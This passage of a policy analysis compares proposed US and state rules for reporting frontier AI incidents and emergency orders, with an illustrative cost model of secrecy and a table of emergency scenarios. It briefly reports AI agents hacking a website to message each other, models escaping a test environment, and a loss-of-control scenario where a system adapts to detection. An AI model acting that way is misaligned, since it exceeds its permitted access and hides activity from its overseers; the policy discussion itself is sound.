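Some alarming events may not be reportable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws' definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report from September that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Apparently nobody was hurt,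 so California's rule on loss of control would probably not have applied, though the law separately covers models that deceive their developer in ways that materially increase catastrophic risk.

A report also achieves little if its recipient has no plan. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, says that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

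### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers much more than the state laws. Developers would have to report a model that could seriously speed up cyberattacks or help people make weapons, even if nobody had misused it. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck had prevented harm. The bill would surely have covered Claude Mythos Preview. Developers would have seven days to report, or less if serious harm were imminent.

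The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders of any imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The ten are the two party leaders in each chamber and the chairs of six committees. When one party controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January 2027, eight of the ten belong to that party. By contrast, the Gang of Eight, the members of Congress who are told about the most sensitive covert actions, is always split evenly between the parties.

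The public would hear nothing. The bill exempts the reports from the Freedom of Information Act and bars the government from using them to regulate or penalise the developer, though officials may use them to deal with the danger. These protections would probably encourage honest reports. But the bill sets no date for publishing the reports later, so a serious incident could remain known only to the developer, some officials and ten politicians indefinitely. Congress could fix this with a delayed-publication clause like the Federal Reserve's.

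The House referred the *AI Incident Reporting Act* to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June (LegiScan, 2026). The bill has not become law.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, the same week OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Co-sponsor Erin Houchin said this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to Trahan's office. But under the July text, developers would report incidents confidentially within 72 hours, and Congress would receive anonymised totals once a year from 2028.

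The bill handles other documents better. A developer that removed sensitive passages from a published safety report would have to say what kind of information it removed and why, and give the regulator the full version. If it released a model confidentially for security reasons, it could delay the public report until a wider release, as long as it gave the regulator the report immediately. That clause would suit a programme like Glasswing.

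The July text would also create the emergency power that current law lacks. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If there was no time for a full finding, the secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days. The order would have to describe the dangerous conduct and the conditions for lifting the restriction, neither of which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick included in his first letter to Anthropic. Four congressional committees would get a copy of the order within three days, with a classified annex if necessary.

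The secretary would have to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind an order, and explain any redactions, but would not have to publish provisional orders. The public would learn of a provisional order if the secretary rescinded it early, but might never learn of one that expired after 45 days unless the developer revealed it, which the bill does not forbid. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so they could have fallen within the 45 days of a provisional order. Requiring the secretary to publish every provisional order when it ends would close this gap.

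The bill lets officials review a developer's redactions to some reports, but nobody outside the Commerce Department would review the secretary's redactions. At a hearing, the developer must receive "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for classified material. An intelligence agency might therefore refuse to let the secretary use its best evidence, and the secretary would have to base the order on weaker evidence.

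The power would be the only legal basis for restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used another law for that purpose, such as the export rules, a court could not enforce the restriction.

### The proposals of December 2026

LegiScan lists the July version of the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee, but Trahan has since revised it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, the Targeted News Service reported. The bill would require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model.

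The SAFE AI Act comes from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. They released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately after the law passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later.

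What officials can keep secret depends partly on who does the testing. Government evaluators' results would be the government's own work, so officials could classify them if disclosure would damage national security. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act rely on independent organisations instead. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire and pay these organisations, so the results would be harder to classify.

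A refusal to approve a model under the MONITOR Act would be a government finding about that model, but customers might notice only that the product was late. None of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws, so reports to California would continue. All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

| Measure | When developers must report an incident | What the public sees of it | Status on 5 December 2026 |
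|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Yearly reports by a state office | Signed |
| EU code of practice | Two or five days for the incidents described above, longer for some others | Nothing automatically | Available for developers to sign |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Seven days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent | Nothing | In a House committee |
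| FRONTIER Act, July text | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if death or serious injury is imminent | Yearly anonymised totals, sent to Congress | In committee; Trahan has since revised it |

### An illustration of the costs

A simple comparison helps show when the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks. The comparison uses invented numbers and does not come from a published study.

Let T be the total cost of announcing a finding, including market losses, help to attackers and faster work by rivals. D is the cost of slower defence under secrecy, and A is the loss of accountability. The chance of a leak is ℓ, and a discovered secret does m times as much harm as an announcement would have done. Secrecy then has an expected cost of D + A + ℓmT, so it costs less than an announcement only if

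D + A < (1 − ℓm)T

Suppose m is 1.2. If the chance of a leak is 10%, the bracket is 0.88, and secrecy is the better choice unless D and A together reach 88% of T. If the chance is 80%, the bracket is 0.04, and almost any harm to defence or accountability makes secrecy the worse choice. Above about 83%, the bracket is negative, so secrecy is always worse. News of the April 2026 bank meeting leaked within two days, so officials who plan to warn a whole industry should assume ℓ is near the top of this range.

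Publishing only part of the finding changes the total. Suppose T is 100, D is 20 and A is 10, and 40 of T's 100 comes from technical details that would help attackers. Officials announce everything else, which adds 60 to the total, and send the details privately to defenders. D then falls to 5 and A to 3. A 10% chance that the details leak adds 0.1 × 1.2 × 40, or 4.8, for a total of about 73.

| | 10% chance that a secret finding leaks | 80% chance |
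|---|---|---|
| Announce everything | 100 | 100 |
| Announce the finding but withhold the details | 73 | 73 |
| Keep the whole finding secret | 42 | 126 |

With these numbers, partial publication becomes cheaper than full secrecy once the chance of a leak passes about 36%.

The formula ignores timing, although a leak does far less harm after the repairs are finished than on the first day. The Bank of England disclosed its secret loans once the danger had passed, and m was probably well below 1. The terms also depend on each other, since telling more defenders reduces D but raises ℓ. The formula assumes that the finding is correct, and it ignores who bears each loss and whether people will believe the next warning. An average can also hide a small chance of a catastrophe. The officials who estimate A are the people whose accountability is at stake, so they will tend to set it too low.

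### Applying the arrangements to five emergencies

Officials would need to combine the arrangements in most emergencies. The table lists the most suitable arrangement to start from in each scenario and the failure officials should plan for.

| Emergency | Arrangement | What the public hears | What stays restricted | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Public alert with advice and an expiry date; details to network operators and affected governments | That a system is outside its developer's control, and what to do | Signs for recognising the system, if it could read them and adapt | The advice is too vague to use |
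| Theft of a model's weights | Public finding with a classified annex | That a theft took place, and broadly what the model can do | How investigators identified the thief | The public version overstates how sure they are |
| Biological misuse | Staged disclosure, starting with the developer, DNA suppliers and health agencies | A general warning, once suppliers have tightened their checks | The way round the safeguards | The warning prompts people to look for it |
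| Sudden jump in hacking ability | Public threshold with classified tests, then staged disclosure | That a model has crossed the threshold, and when to expect repairs | The tests and the unrepaired flaws | Details leak before slower organisations install the repairs |
| Breakthrough abroad | Closed notice to legislators, with a date for publication | Nothing at first, then the finding and the measures taken | The intelligence source | Officials keep postponing the date |
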